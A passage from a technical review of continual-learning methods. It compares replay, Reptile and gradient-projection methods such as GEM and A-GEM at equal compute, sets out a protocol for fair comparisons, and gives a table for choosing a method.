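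Replay and Reptile both lowered the final loss at every model size. With 1.1 billion parameters, adding Reptile to 25% replay reduced the rise in English loss from 0.28 to 0.07, but at the other three model sizes the rise was slightly larger with Reptile. These losses give little support for the researchers' conclusion that combining replay and Reptile also reduces forgetting.

Most of the improvement appeared before the model had anything to forget. Just after English training, the largest model had an English loss of 1.90 without replay, 1.20 with 25% replay, and 0.95 with both replay and Reptile. At that stage, replay could only repeat earlier English text, and a third more computation would not normally reduce the loss this much. The paper also does not report whether the gradients became better aligned. Its results are a reason to try Reptile, which adds almost no overhead, but they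 are weak evidence that alignment prevents forgetting.

Earlier results on small networks were mixed. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories*, Riemer and colleagues' method beat plain replay on Permuted MNIST with the largest memory, 81.2% to 79.8%, but did worse on CIFAR-100, 62.6% to 68.5%.

The language model study did not test GEM, A-GEM or any other projection method. The closest comparison comes from Hu, Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and found that their repaired projection method and replay of 5% of the old data performed almost equally well.

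### Comparisons under a fixed compute budget

For the same amount of new text, 25% replay takes 1.33 times as much computation as training without replay, and 50% takes twice as much. The extra computation could instead be used to train a larger model. The 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay needed about as much computation as the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay, and its final loss was lower (2.29 compared with 2.50). The researchers fitted curves to all the results and concluded that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% is not.

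In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues aimed to give every method the same amount of computation. They trained an image network on data that arrived in 20 portions, with unlimited storage but too little computation to revisit everything. The baseline trained on a sample of all the data so far. Methods that needed more computation per step got fewer training steps. Distillation, for example, needs one extra forward pass per step and got two thirds as many steps as the baseline. This was slightly too few, because a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so three quarters as many steps would have matched the baseline's total computation.

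No method consistently beat the baseline. On a stream of landmark photographs, the baseline's accuracy averaged 35.7% over time, compared with 26.4% for one of the better distillation methods. The gap in final accuracy shrank from 11.4 points to 3.9 when the budget rose tenfold, which suggests that much of the gap arose because the distillation method had fewer training steps.

Prabhu and colleagues did not test GEM or A-GEM, but their way of counting compute is easy to apply to them. A reference gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, so each stored example takes as much compute as a training example. With 32 new texts and a reference batch of 32, A-GEM processes 64 texts per step, the same as replay with a 50% share of old text. A-GEM is therefore preferable to this form of replay only if it is more accurate.

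GEM's computation is much harder to justify. In the earlier example with 20 tasks of 64 texts each, one GEM step processes 1,312 texts. Replay could take about 20 steps of 64 texts with the same computation, so one GEM step would have to improve the model as much as about 20 replay steps.

### Where replay falls short

Replay, GEM and A-GEM all store old examples, so none of them can be used if the old data has to be deleted. Methods like GPM and InfLoRA, which store only directions, can still be used, and so can methods that work from the model's weights.

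Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete old data. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that storing CLEAR, a large continual learning benchmark, costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. They also doubt that deleting examples is enough to protect privacy, since a trained model can memorize its data and other researchers have reconstructed many training images from a network's weights alone. The directions that projection methods store could also reveal something about the data, because in a network's first layer they are combinations of the original inputs. A legal duty to delete the data might therefore cover them too.

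The other argument for projection is that it can constrain each old task separately, as GEM does. A-GEM averages over the old tasks, so it can miss a conflict with one of them, and replay with 19 old tasks gives that task only a nineteenth of the weight on old data. GEM corrects the update for that task specifically. Giving the task more weight in replay would also help, but someone has to choose that weight in advance, whereas GEM computes it at every step.

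This guarantee covers only the stored examples, and Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM was hardly better than A-GEM at limiting the worst forgetting on test images. A separate constraint therefore makes sense mainly for a task with a large, representative memory. If only one task is critical, training can replay all the stored examples and add a single constraint for that task, which requires one extra reference pass per step.

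### How to run the comparison

A fair test compares four versions of the same training run: no protection, replay, projection, and replay with projection. If the projection method stores examples, every version with a memory should store the same examples, chosen by the same rule. Otherwise the test may measure, for example, the difference between a ring buffer and reservoir sampling. All four versions should also use the same optimizer, and the test should check that its actual parameter changes still satisfy the constraints in the versions with projection.

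The comparison should set a total compute budget and count every example that goes through the model, including those used for reference gradients. A forward and backward pass together count as one unit, and a forward pass alone counts as a third of a unit. The total should also include the arithmetic for projections and SVDs. The results should include measured time as well, since the count doesn't capture delays from a slow solver or data transfer. A method that uses less than its budget should get more training steps or a larger share of replay.

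Chaudhry and colleagues chose their settings on tasks that played no part in the final test, and a comparison of projection with replay should do the same. Each method needs its own search over learning rates, with the same number of trial runs. For replay, the search should also include the share of old examples.

The comparison needs at least five random seeds, with the order of the tasks varied as well as the initial weights. Five can be too few to detect small differences. On CIFAR-100 with the largest memory, the reported spread was 1.8 points for replay with a ring buffer and 1.2 for A-GEM. If these are standard deviations, the difference between the two averages is 1.2 points with a standard error of about 1 point, almost as large as the difference. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 20 seeds. Running every method on the same seeds and task orders and comparing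 the results pair by pair usually reduces the noise.

A comparison of projection and replay should report the average forgetting across tasks and the worst forgetting on any single task, both measured on held-out examples. It should also include tests during training, especially in the first steps of each new task. De Lange and colleagues show that testing only at the end of each task can miss large drops in accuracy. On Split miniImageNet, replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each old task reached during training averaged 0.5% when they tested after every step, and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps. To limit computation, they used 1,000 test examples per task.

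The comparison needs each method's accuracy on each task just after training on it, because a method can avoid forgetting by hardly learning. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the speed of learning by averaging accuracy on the new task before training and after each of its first ten batches.

The **violation rate** is how often the projection changes the update. It helps to record this along with how much of the gradient the projection removes. If the projection almost never acts, as with A-GEM on top of replay, any difference in accuracy must be noise or an error in the code. If it acts at nearly every step and removes most of the gradient, the model will probably learn new tasks slowly. For methods without a sign test, the equivalent measure is the share of the gradient that lies in the protected subspace.

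Projection is worth using if it beats replay at equal compute by more than the noise, or if it prevents forgetting on a critical task when replay does not. If old data is unavailable, the baselines should be training without protection against forgetting and, for language models, replay of text the model generates itself.

### Choosing a method

The table lists suggestions for what to try first. "Few" parameters means a small network or adapters with up to a few million parameters, and "many" means billions.

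| May old data be kept? | Are task boundaries known? | Parameters trained | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Few or many | Replay, starting with about 25% old examples |
| Yes, and one task must not get worse | Only that task's examples need a label | Few | Replay with a separate constraint for that task |
| Yes, and one task must not get worse | Only that task's examples need a label | Many | Replay with extra weight on that task, then a constraint if this fails |
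| No | Yes | Few | SGP for a small network, InfLoRA for adapters |
| No | Yes | Many | Replay of generated text, or Nayak and colleagues' projection based on the weights |
| No | No | Few or many | Replay of generated text for language models; otherwise, update the protected directions at fixed intervals |

The last row has the least evidence. Most methods that store directions update them when a task ends, and updating them at fixed intervals could use up the free directions quickly. The 25% in the first row comes from pre-training on 100 billion tokens per language, so shorter fine-tuning runs may need a different share.
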